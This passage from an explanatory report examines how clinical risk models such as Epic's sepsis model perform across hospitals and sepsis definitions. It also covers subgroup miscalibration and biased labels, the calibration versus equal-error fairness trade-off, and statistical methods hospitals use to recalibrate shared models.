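No single set of predicted risks can be calibrated for several definitions of sepsis at once (see the first section). The results from Mass General Brigham show how the choice of definition affects a hospital that uses the model. Sepsis-3, the definition the hospitals had used to train it, requires suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. SEP-1, the basis for mandatory quality reporting in the United States, uses older criteria for inflammation, such as an abnormal pulse or temperature, along with organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, a definition for public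 health surveillance, requires sustained antibiotic treatment. The last column of the table uses a cutoff that balances sensitivity and specificity.

| Definition | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Expected calibration error | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.05 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.07 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 5.9% |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1 but was also worst calibrated under it. Much of the miscalibration occurs because SEP-1 counts fewer patients as having sepsis, so risks that were right on average for Sepsis-3 would be about 2.4 times too high for SEP-1. A hospital that bought the model to improve its SEP-1 reporting and looked only at the AUROC of 0.94 would think the model performed well. It would then get about 14 false alarms for each true one, compared with 8 under Sepsis-3.

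Differing definitions of sepsis also help explain the dispute over version 1. Dutta and colleagues cite one evaluation that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. The 2021 Michigan study used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and found 0.63. Karandeep Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

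### Counting stays or counting scores

All the figures above count each encounter once, which Tuttle and colleagues argue makes the model look better than it is. They took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score in the whole stay for everyone else. This common method ignores any false alarms a patient had days before developing sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off a false alarm, because they went home after a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it. Counting hourly predictions instead of stays raised the number of false alarms per true one from six to 24.

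Wong and colleagues also compared how many high scores staff would have to check to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours. The number was 69 at Michigan, 60 at Oregon, 43 at MetroHealth and 24 at Emory. Emory did best by this measure and Oregon was second worst, although Oregon had the fewest false alarms per true alarm when each encounter counted once. Oregon's patients stayed longer and had a median of 83 scores each, compared with 16 at Emory and 11 at MetroHealth, so its staff had many more chances to see a high score that was not followed by sepsis within four hours.

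Tuttle and colleagues' hour-by-hour AUROC of 0.62 is still much lower than the other prediction-level results for version 2, which were 0.75 to 0.86 at the four systems and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham. The other studies had retrained the model, but the method of calculation may explain more of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues computed an AUROC for each hour after admission and then averaged them. In their data, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours, and scores reached 25 far more often in the first two hours than later. Scoring patients higher early in a stay therefore raises an AUROC computed over all scores at once, but not the hourly average, which compares only patients who have been in hospital for the same time.

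The right count depends on how the model is used. A hospital that adds patients to a watch list once per stay can reasonably count stays, as Wong and colleagues suggest. The second count is closer to the experience of a nurse whose screen shows a new alert every few hours.

### When alerts influence the diagnosis

Clinicians at the four systems saw the alerts during data collection, which could make the model look better than it is. A patient counts as having sepsis under Sepsis-3 only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a clinician to do both. Some false alarms would then appear in the records as true ones. Patients who had sepsis but never received treatment would not count as cases.

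Wong and colleagues give two reasons to think the effect was small. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch to version 2, and version 1 had already been sending alerts in the same way. But the second reason weakens the first, because if version 1's alerts had already raised the recorded rate, the switch might not have changed it. The silent tests, in which clinicians did not see the scores, are better evidence. The AUROCs were 0.89 at Mass General Brigham and 0.86 at the Boston hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, within the range of the other four systems. Alerts are therefore unlikely to account for most of version 2's performance.

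Version 2 also depends less than version 1 on treatment that has already begun. When Wong and colleagues moved the onset of sepsis back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only about 0.02 at most sites. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they discarded all scores recorded after the first lactate order. This is still well above version 1's AUROC of 0.47 at Michigan under a similar test.

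### The meta-analysis and Epic's reply

Patel and colleagues pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model's pooled AUROC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. The readmission model's was 0.70, compared with the 0.73 Epic reported, and the end-of-life index's was 0.76, compared with 0.89. The deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, had an AUROC of 0.79, close to Epic's reported 0.80.

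The sepsis figure is less general than one would expect from 922,754 encounters. Nine of its 11 results come from the hospitals in the 2023 letter, and the other two come from Michigan over overlapping periods, so some patients are counted twice. Patel and colleagues estimated that 99.7% of the variation between the sepsis results reflected real differences between sites rather than chance, so an average is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect. They could not pool calibration because most studies did not report it.

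In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that the studies were largely of first-generation models, that hospitals can now adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients, and that an independent test at four health systems had validated it. The first point is correct for sepsis, where all the pooled results are for version 1, but more than 100 organisations were still using that version in August 2025. The four-system test, by Wong and colleagues, supports Epic's claim of better ranking. However, even after every site had retrained the model, the score needed to reach the same sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37.

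That test cannot show how much the retraining helped, because the researchers had no results for the model without it. Tuttle and colleagues tested a version that had not been retrained and found an AUROC of 0.86, in the middle of the range for the retrained ones, but they used different patients and different rules for choosing scores. A fair comparison would require running both versions on the same patients.

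Some hospitals also have too few patients to retrain the model. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters, according to Patel and colleagues. The two critical access hospitals at Mass General Brigham together had 11,215 in five and a half months, so they would need almost a year and a half to collect enough even if they pooled their records.

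## Patient groups hidden by a correct average

A model can appear calibrated when a hospital checks it on its own patients and still give some of them the wrong risk. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 10%, but the actual risk is 8% for 900 of them and 28% for the other 100, perhaps those on dialysis. The two groups would have 72 and 28 events, 100 in all, so the average risk is 10% and the point on the calibration plot lies on the diagonal.

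Hospital A, with its 5% threshold, acts on all 1,000 patients, which is right because both actual risks are above 5%. Hospital B, with its 20% threshold, acts on none of them. That is right for the 900 but wrong for the 100 whose risk is 28%. For each of those 100, the added expected harm equals that of (0.28 − 0.20) × 5 = 0.40 false alarms, or 40 in all. If instead 500 of the patients had a risk of 3% and 500 had a risk of 17%, Hospital A would needlessly act on the first 500, with the same added harm per patient, and Hospital B would be right to act on none.

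The expected calibration error (ECE) and the calibration decision loss are both zero in these examples because they compare each predicted risk with the event rate among all patients who received that prediction. An analyst can find the error only by dividing patients according to something other than predicted risk.

### How a model gets a group wrong

A small group has little influence on a model's fit. Suppose a high reading on a blood marker triples the odds of an event in most patients but doesn't change them in a group that makes up 5% of the training data. A model with a single weight for the marker will learn an effect close to threefold and overestimate the risk of group members who have a high reading. A more flexible model could learn the exception with enough cases from the group, but the usual protections against overfitting pull its estimates towards the majority pattern.

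With enough data, miscalibration within patient groups can be small. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, argue that ordinary training should produce a model calibrated in every group if the sample is large and the inputs reveal each patient's group. They tested this on insurance records of 5.8 million Americans, predicting heart attacks and strokes over ten years. A model trained on everyone usually ranked patients in each group best, although models trained separately for each group were better calibrated for some groups. Few hospitals have data on that scale. *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures*, a 2026 study of antibiotic resistance in intensive care, tested its models on a sample with only 17 Black, 15 Asian and 13 Hispanic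 admissions, too few for reliable estimates in any of those groups.

More data will not help if the model lacks the variable that separates the groups. If nothing in the record distinguishes the 100 patients from the 900, 10% is the best prediction available for all of them. *Designing equitable algorithms* describes a diabetes model that leaves out race and ethnicity. The model would fail to recommend screening for nearly 14% of Asian patients even though they could expect to benefit, and would recommend it for about 9% of white patients who could expect to be worse off for it.

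Whether to add race to such a model is disputed. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, report that supporters expect more accurate decisions for every group, while opponents fear that including race presents it as a biological fact and leads to racialised treatment. In lung cancer models, race stands in for factors such as access to care and exposure to carcinogens, so measuring those directly would reduce the need to include race.

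Inputs can also be less accurate for some patients. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, have systematic errors that differ between racial groups, as *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes. The same reading can therefore mean a different risk for patients from different groups.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong for a group

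In the cases so far, a hospital could find the error by drawing a calibration plot for each group. That check fails when the recorded outcomes are biased.

Developers often label patients who never had a test as not having the condition. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) shows how this biases a model when doctors test one group less than another at the same risk. Suppose 24% of patients in each of two groups have a condition, and doctors test a random 90% of one group and 60% of the other. The recorded rates will be 21.6% and 14.4%. A model trained on these records will predict those rates, and its calibration plot will look perfect in both groups. Hospital B will act on the first group and pass over the second, although their risks are the same. In practice, doctors test the patients who look most ill, so they miss fewer cases than random testing would.

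Testing rates differ between Black and white patients, but that alone does not prove that the labels are biased. Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions*, examined 3.7 million emergency visits that ended in discharge with a diagnosis such as chest or abdominal pain. Black patients had lower odds of a related test than white patients. The researchers suggest that white patients may be getting more unnecessary tests. If so, the extra tests would find few cases, and the recorded disease rates would be close to the true ones in both groups.

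A well-known example of a biased label comes from a commercial program that many US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program predicted each patient's medical costs and used that prediction as a measure of need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the program's scores with the later health and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both races. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995.

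But the hospital had spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

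Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. Doctors could override the program's suggestions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if enrolment had depended on the score alone.

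### Why groups differ between hospitals

Errors that cancel out in one hospital's mix of patients may not cancel out in another's, so the group these 100 patients belong to may be easy to find at some hospitals and invisible at others. For example, where the group makes up 40% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10%, the event rate among all patients with that prediction is 16%, and the ordinary calibration plot shows the error. A vendor that looks for the group at only one hospital may therefore miss it and have no correction to send to its customers.

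Hospitals may also put different people under the same label. Obermeyer and colleagues put anyone who identified as Black in the Black group. Pfohl and colleagues put anyone recorded as Hispanic in the Hispanic group, whatever their race. A patient who is both would be in the Black group in the first study and the Hispanic group in the second. Records can also omit a patient's race or ethnicity, or list it incorrectly.

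Even when hospitals define a group identically, the group's actual risk can differ between them. If race stands in for access to care, its link with risk will be weaker in a city where access is more equal. A correction for a group can therefore fail at a new hospital for the same reasons as the original model, so evidence that it works there has to come from that hospital's patients.

### Better on average, worse for some

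Correcting a model's average prediction can move its errors onto a smaller group. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 30%, when the actual risk is 15% for 900 of them and 28% for the other 100. The overall event rate is 16.3%, so a hospital that adjusts the scores to match its outcomes will lower all these predictions to 16.3%. The prediction is now almost right for the 900, but the error for the 100 has grown from 2 percentage points to nearly 12. Before the adjustment, Hospital B acted on everyone, which was the wrong decision for the 900 and produced a loss equivalent to 0.25 false alarms for each of them. Now it acts on no one, which is the wrong decision for the 100 and produces a loss of 0.40 for each. Its total loss drops from 225 to 40, but the smaller group now bears all of it.

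Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2026) reported an effect of this kind in *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*. They used 8.9 million hospital stays in Ontario to predict which patients over 65 would remain in hospital after they no longer needed acute care, which happened in 8.9% of stays. They trained the model on a sample with extra delayed cases, so its raw predictions were far too high. They corrected this with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the model's output and applies the same adjustment to everyone. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.323 to 0.138 and the Brier score from 0.175 to 0.069.

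The researchers divided the ECE of women by that of men, the ECE of rural residents by that of urban residents, and the ECE of people in areas of high residential instability by that of everyone else. A ratio of 1 means equal error. Platt scaling moved the ratios further from 1.

The ratio between two groups' errors can rise even when both groups benefit. If their errors fall from 0.30 and 0.36 to 0.12 and 0.16, the ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.33, although the gap shrinks. It is also unclear what the study's reported error measures, because the ECE is about twice the Brier score in all four recalibrated models. A calibrated model would give exactly that result if the analysts had compared each prediction with the patient's own outcome of 0 or 1, instead of comparing averages within groups of patients. Measured that way, the error is larger wherever the event is more common. Women had a delayed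 discharge in 10.3% of stays and men in 7.6%, so a model that predicted those rates for every woman and every man would have a ratio of about 1.3 despite perfect calibration in both groups. The study is therefore weak evidence that Platt scaling harmed anyone, though it could have.

The researchers also fitted a separate adjustment for each group. Separate adjustments by residential instability brought the ratio for sex to 0.975, but the ratios for rural residence and instability itself remained between 1.21 and 1.36. Separate adjustments by sex gave nearly equal errors for men and women but did less well for instability. Ghazalbash and colleagues gave no confidence intervals, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Because every patient belongs to several groups at once, adjusting for one grouping can leave errors in another. Multicalibration, which a later section explains, is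 meant to address this general problem.

### Calibrated scores and equal error rates

One idea of fairness is that a model should be calibrated in every group. Another is that it should make mistakes equally often in each group, so that a woman with sepsis is as likely to get an alert as a man with sepsis. These goals usually conflict when the predicted event is more common in one group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for scores. They asked for calibration within each group and for two kinds of balance. Patients with the event should have the same average score in both groups, and so should patients without it. Let π be a group's prevalence, y the average score of its patients with the event and x the average score of the rest. If the score is calibrated, the group's overall average score equals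 its prevalence, so

(1 − π) × x + π × y = π,

which rearranges to

x = π / (1 − π) × (1 − y).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If π differs, that is possible only when y = 1, which makes x = 0, so the model would have to predict every outcome perfectly. For example, if patients with the event have an average score of 0.40 in both groups, patients without it average 0.067 in a group with a prevalence of 10% and 0.032 in a group with a prevalence of 5%. The researchers also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the prevalences are nearly equal.

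Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. The false positive rate, which is the share of patients without the event who get an alert, satisfies

false positive rate = π / (1 − π) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity,

where PPV is the positive predictive value. Suppose a quarter of alerts are correct in both groups and the model catches 60% of cases in both. The false positive rate is then 20% where the prevalence is 10%, and 9.5% where it is 5%.

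Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Defenders replied that the program's scores were calibrated for both races. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with rates that different, calibrated scores were almost bound to produce the disparity ProPublica found.

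### Which standard to apply

The case for equal error rates is that two people with the same outcome should be equally likely to be misclassified. Chouldechova shows that if a high score brings a harsher penalty, people who would never have reoffended are punished more on average in the group with the higher false positive rate. That argument applies less directly to a hospital, where an alert usually brings extra care, so the objection is to false negatives. For example, some researchers have criticised US lung cancer screening criteria for missing a larger share of Black patients with the disease.

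Coots and colleagues reply that equalising these rates can harm the patients it is meant to help. They applied a risk model to data from a screening trial, and at the recommended threshold of 2% it missed 44% of cancers in Hispanic people, 28% in Asian people, 13% in white people and 10% in Black people. Bringing all four rates to about 15% would require thresholds of 1.1%, 1.3%, 2.1% and 2.3% respectively. By the threshold formula, a missed cancer would then count as much as 90 needless scans in a Hispanic person but only 42 in a Black person. Black patients with a risk between 2% and 2.3% would lose a scan they could expect to benefit from.

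Pfohl and colleagues studied the same question by training models with a penalty for unequal error rates, then measuring net benefit at the 7.5% and 20% thresholds that guidelines use for prescribing statins. A strong penalty equalised the error rates by moving everyone's predicted risk towards the average, and net benefit fell in every group. Adjusting the thresholds to correct for the miscalibration recovered most of the loss but made the error rates unequal again. A mild penalty improved calibration slightly, because the original model had overestimated risk. But after the same threshold adjustment, none of the alternatives gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training. They conclude that developers should aim for a model that is calibrated and predicts well in each group, and choose the threshold based on the harms and benefits of treatment.

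*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proposes a compromise in which the scores stay calibrated and only the decisions based on them must meet the equal-error standard. Applied to COMPAS, the method removed the imbalance in error rates without affecting the scores' calibration. A vendor could therefore supply the same calibrated risks to every hospital and let each decide whether to equalise errors. A hospital that equalised them with group thresholds would still face the losses that Coots and colleagues describe.

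For a model that many hospitals share, calibration within groups is the more useful requirement, because without it a hospital's threshold corresponds to a different actual risk in each group. But it protects patients only if the outcome is measured equally well in every group. The program Obermeyer studied would have passed a calibration test on costs, and Pfohl and colleagues recommend testing such models against a better measure of illness. A group can also contain smaller groups whose prediction errors cancel out, as they did among the hospital's 1,000 patients.

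A hospital without enough staff to treat every patient above its preferred threshold has to decide who goes without. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes comparing each group's net benefit, standardised for prevalence, before and after a model's introduction. A short-staffed hospital could set a threshold closer to the ideal one for the group that benefits least, accepting a lower total net benefit. The method can list the thresholds for which no alternative is better for both that group and the total, but the hospital still has to choose among them.

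## Recalibrating the model at each hospital

A hospital that finds a shared model miscalibrated on its own patients can often adjust the predicted risks without changing the model. The options range from estimating one number to replacing the model, and a hospital needs more patients to estimate more numbers from its own outcomes.

### Shifting every risk by the same amount

The simplest method adds a constant to the log-odds of every prediction. Writing logit p for ln(p / (1 − p)), the adjusted risk p′ satisfies

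logit p′ = a + logit p.

The hospital chooses a so that the average adjusted risk equals its own event rate. If a is −0.5, a predicted risk of 10% becomes 6% and 40% becomes 29%. Statisticians call this recalibration in the large. It corrects the whole calibration curve if the hospital differs from the training data only in prevalence. It does not correct predicted risks that are too extreme or too moderate.

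A hospital that knows its event rate can make a similar shift with the prevalence formula described earlier, without matching predictions to outcomes. But the formula tends to overcorrect when a hospital simply admits more high-risk patients. Estimating a from local outcomes avoids this because it compares the number of events with the risks the model gave the same patients.

*ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) tested the prevalence formula on models that predict whether a patient's infection will resist a particular antibiotic. Hospitals already publish their local resistance rates in a table called an antibiogram, so a doctor could enter the rate and get an adjusted risk. The researchers trained models on patients from three of four US academic medical centres, recalibrated them on other patients from the same three, and applied them to the fourth. They repeated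 this with each centre left out in turn.

The adjustment reduced the expected calibration error in 15 of 20 comparisons, and the average error fell from 0.044 to 0.033. In the five comparisons where the local resistance rate differed from the training rate by at least three percentage points, the error fell in four, and the average fell from 0.061 to 0.037. More than half of the error remained even where the rates differed most. The test also favored the formula, because it used the actual resistance rate among the test patients, whereas a hospital would have to rely on last year's antibiogram. In a separate simulation with a local resistance rate of 40%, the median error fell from 0.20 to 0.06. The researchers had created that rate by resampling patients with and without resistance, so the formula's main assumption was true by design.

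### Adjusting the slope as well

Logistic recalibration estimates two numbers:

logit p′ = a + b × logit p.

A value of b below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle, and a value above 1 spreads them out. Platt scaling is the same method applied to a raw score that need not be a probability. As long as b is positive, patients stay in the same order and the AUROC does not change. The method cannot correct a curve that bends in only one place, as happens when a hospital gives a preventive treatment only to patients above a certain risk.

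*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (Liou, Scott and colleagues, 2024) compared both methods at Mount Sinai, a health system in New York. Its model, MUST-Plus, had been estimating the risk of malnutrition at five hospitals since 2020, and dietitians used its estimates to decide which patients to see first. The researchers fitted the adjustments on pooled data from nearly 50,000 patients admitted to the five hospitals in 2021 and 2022, then tested them on 17,278 patients admitted in the first nine months of 2023. Dietitians had diagnosed malnutrition in about 23% of the test patients.

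| | No adjustment | Intercept only | Intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration intercept | −1.17 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| Calibration slope | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0.88 |
| Average gap between predicted and actual risk | 19 points | 4 points | 1 point |
| Largest gap | 26 points | 22 points | 3 points |

The intercepts appear to come from fits that also let the slope vary, so the 0.36 does not mean that the shifted risks were too low on average. Shifting the intercept removed most of the average error but little of the largest error. Reducing that error required changing the slope.

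Recalibration improved calibration, but sensitivity fell from 0.75 to 0.35 while specificity rose from 0.74 to 0.93, probably because the cutoffs were not converted to the new scale. Each hospital flagged patients above a cutoff between 0.44 and 0.58, which it had chosen to balance sensitivity and specificity on the original scores. Under the original intercept and slope, those cutoffs correspond to actual risks of about 18% to 33%. Applied to the recalibrated risks, the same cutoffs flag only patients with an actual risk of at least 44% to 58%, depending on the hospital. Liou and colleagues expect lower cutoffs to improve sensitivity, and converting each cutoff along with the scores would restore the original alerts exactly.

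For every 1,000 patients, the recalibrated model with the old cutoffs misses about 92 more malnourished patients and avoids about 146 unnecessary referrals to a dietitian. That is an improvement only if a missed case is less than 1.6 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. If a vendor recalibrates a model without telling its customers to review their cutoffs, the alerts could therefore get worse even though the predicted risks are more accurate.

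The original model also overestimated risk more for women than for men, with intercepts of −1.49 and −0.88. After logistic recalibration, the intercepts were −0.11 and 0. A single adjustment for everyone could not have removed this difference, because it gives a man and a woman with the same original score the same new score. The researchers therefore probably adjusted each sex separately, although the paper describes a single fit on all patients. The results are good evidence that separate adjustments worked, but not that a hospital could correct both groups with a single adjustment.

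### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a patient with a higher score should not receive a lower risk. It finds the non-decreasing function of the score that best fits the outcomes. The usual algorithm, Pool Adjacent Violators, dates from 1955. It starts with the observed event rate at each score and merges neighbouring scores wherever the rate falls as the score rises.

The table shows 1,000 patients in five groups of 200.

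| Group | Predicted risk | Events | Event rate | Recalibrated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 7% | 18 | 9% | 8% |
| 3 | 12% | 20 | 10% | 8% |
| 4 | 24% | 10 | 5% | 8% |
| 5 | 45% | 60 | 30% | 30% |

The event rate rises until group 4, where it drops from 10% to 5%. The algorithm merges groups 3 and 4, which together have 30 events in 400 patients, or 7.5%. That is lower than the 9% in group 2, so the algorithm merges group 2 as well, giving 48 events in 600 patients, or 8%. The algorithm then stops because the rates, now 1%, 8% and 30%, are in increasing order.

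Hospital B, which has a 20% threshold, used to act on group 4 and no longer does. It avoids 190 false alarms but misses 10 cases, which it counts as 40 false alarms, so its net gain is equivalent to avoiding 150 false alarms.

Isotonic regression can fit a bend anywhere in the curve, but it needs more data than an adjustment with only two parameters, and it gives the same predicted risk to some patients whom the model had ranked differently. The algorithm starts with each patient as a separate group, whose event rate is 0 or 1, so if the patient with the highest score had the event, every future patient with that score or a higher one would get a predicted risk of 100%.

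Recalibration can greatly improve calibration when samples are large. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues trained models at one centre and tested them on later patients there, and isotonic recalibration reduced the median expected calibration error from 0.32 to 0.014. The 0.014 figure is somewhat optimistic because they used the same test patients to choose between recalibration methods and to measure the result.

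### One fit for every cost ratio

A hospital can use the standard isotonic regression fit whatever its alert threshold. This fit, computed by Pool Adjacent Violators, minimises squared error, which is only one of many proper losses. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, on the patients used for fitting, it has the lowest possible loss of any non-decreasing adjustment for every proper loss. Earlier work had shown this for a narrower class of losses.

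The proof relies on the fact that moving a prediction closer to the true event rate never increases a proper loss. Consider groups 3 and 4 in the table, with event rates of 10% and 5%. Any non-decreasing adjustment that separates them must give group 4 the higher risk, which is the wrong way round. There are three possibilities:

- If it gives them 6% and 9%, raising group 3 to 9% brings it closer to 10%.
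- If it gives them 7% and 12%, lowering group 4 to 7% brings it closer to 5%.
- If it gives them 3% and 14%, moving both to 7% brings each one closer to its own rate.

In every case, giving the two groups the same risk is at least as good, whatever the loss, so they can be merged. The same argument applies after each merger. Once no violations remain, the best single risk for each merged group is its event rate, because the loss is proper.

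A hospital can therefore recalibrate once and let its wards apply different thresholds to the same adjusted risks. Each ward does as well on the fitting data as if it had searched for its own best cutoff on the original score. If the hospital later decides that a missed case is more or less serious than it had assumed, it can change the threshold without refitting. Logistic recalibration has no such guarantee, because the best values of a and b for one threshold may not be the best for another. Gopalan and colleagues know of no other natural family of adjustments, apart from the family of all functions, in which a single member is best for every proper loss.

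For future patients, the guarantee holds up to an error that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. This error matters more when events are rare. If a missed case counts as a loss of 1 and 3% of patients have sepsis, an error of 0.01 per patient is a third of the average loss from never alerting.

The guarantee also does not cover adjustments that reverse the order of patients, because isotonic regression can only merge groups that the model ranked in the wrong order. Gopalan and colleagues show that a cruder method does better in such cases. The hospital sorts patients by score into equal-sized groups and replaces each prediction with its group's event rate. With enough groups, this method does nearly as well as adjustments that lead the hospital to act on several separate ranges of the score.

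### Refitting, and choosing how much to change

None of these adjustments helps if the predictors have different effects at the new hospital. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* notes that researchers may then have to re-estimate each predictor's effect. Unlike a non-decreasing adjustment, this refitting can improve the ranking of patients.

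Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each of three German hospitals and ran them in daily care. The models had an average AUROC of 94.2% using records up to discharge. This fell to 86.3% when the researchers applied each hospital's models to the other hospitals' patients. Recalibration that keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk could not have recovered that loss, because it leaves AUROC unchanged.

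The comparison favours local training more than a comparison with a vendor's model would, because each imported model came from a single hospital. In the antibiotic study, a model trained on all four centres ranked patients almost equally well with or without the patient's centre as an input, with a median difference in AUROC of less than 0.001. Training on the pooled data had apparently captured most of what was specific to each centre.

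Refitting is also the easiest method to get wrong. Van Hoorde, Vergouwe and colleagues (2013), in *Simple dichotomous updating methods improved the validity of polytomous prediction models*, found that refitting models with several possible outcomes on local data gave unstable results. They preferred recalibration unless the local sample was large.

A hospital can let its data decide how far to go. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, proposed a sequence of statistical tests for this, and *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* sets out its steps. The hospital first refits the model on its own patients. It then compares the refitted version with simpler options in turn:

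1. If the refitted model does not fit significantly better than the original, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, if it does not fit significantly better than the original with a shifted intercept, shift the intercept.
3. Otherwise, if it does not fit significantly better than the logistic recalibration, use the logistic recalibration.
4. Otherwise, use the refitted model.

Each test uses twice the difference in log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model's probabilities match the outcomes. For a model with ten predictors, at the usual 5% level, this statistic must exceed 19.7 when the refitted model is compared with the original, 18.3 when it is compared with the shifted model, and 16.9 when it is compared with the logistic recalibration. If the statistic is 38 against the original but only 16 against the shifted model, the hospital shifts the intercept and does no further tests.

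In one of Vergouwe and colleagues' examples, a direct comparison of the refitted model with the original was statistically significant, so a hospital using that test alone would have adopted the refitted model. But the refitted model was overfitted, with a slope of 0.86 in internal validation. The closed procedure selected the intercept shift, which did not overfit.

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* applied the procedure to one model every quarter for six years. The procedure left the model unchanged 12 times, shifted the intercept 3 times, changed the intercept and slope 4 times, and refitted the model 5 times.

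The procedure has two weaknesses for hospitals that share a model. A small hospital will rarely have enough patients for a significant result, so it will tend to keep the original model even when the model is badly miscalibrated. The tests also require access to the model's inputs and form, which customers of a proprietary model may not have, although they can still adjust its output.

### Hospitals with few patients

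A small hospital's own estimate of the shift it needs is noisy, but the average shift across all hospitals may not suit it. It can combine the two. Suppose the shifts that hospitals need vary around their average with a standard deviation of τ, and the hospital's own estimate has a standard error of σ. The best weight for its own estimate is

τ² / (τ² + σ²),

and the rest of the weight goes to the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each local estimate towards the average.

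If τ is 0.3, the hospital gives its own estimate a weight of 0.5 when σ is also 0.3, and 0.9 when σ is 0.1. The standard error of an intercept shift is about 1 / √(sum of p × (1 − p) over patients). For patients like those in the earlier example, where 33 of 1,000 were cases, σ would be 0.3 at about 400 patients and 13 cases, and 0.1 at about 3,600 patients and 119 cases.

If a hospital's own data suggest a shift of 0.6 in log-odds and the average across hospitals is 0, using the hospital's estimate alone would change a predicted risk of 10% to 17%. Combining the two with a weight of 0.5 on the hospital's estimate would change it to 13%, and a weight of 0.9 would change it to 16%. At a weight of 0.5, the combined estimate has a typical error of 0.21, compared with 0.3 for either the hospital's estimate or the average alone.

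A single hospital cannot calculate τ, because that requires estimates from many hospitals, but a vendor could calculate it for its customers. A value of 0.3 is plausible, since the six Dutch hospitals described earlier had intercepts from −0.37 to 0.49, although some of that spread was due to chance.

The weight can also be written as n / (n + n₀), where n is the number of local patients and n₀ is the number at which the weight reaches one half, about 400 in the example. *When Average Calibration Fails* (Shahid, 2026) used this form for a related problem in brain imaging, where a model outlines tumours on scans and a threshold makes the outline larger or smaller. The researcher sets the threshold so that the outline misses no more than 10% of the tumour on average. The data came from 20 hospitals, each with 3 to 255 patients for setting the threshold.

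| Method | Hospitals above the 10% limit | Size of outline compared with tumour |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold from pooled patients | 8.0 | 1.5 times |
| Separate threshold at each hospital | 1.3 | 83 times |
| Shrinkage with n₀ = 19 | 2.7 | 2.0 times |
| Simple average of the hospitals' thresholds | 1.7 | 2.3 times |

The counts are averages over three random splits of the data. Under the pooled threshold the average hospital looked safe, but the worst one missed 17.8% of the tumour. Separate thresholds protected nearly every hospital, but the smallest ones had so little data that they had to outline almost the whole scan to meet the method's safety margin.

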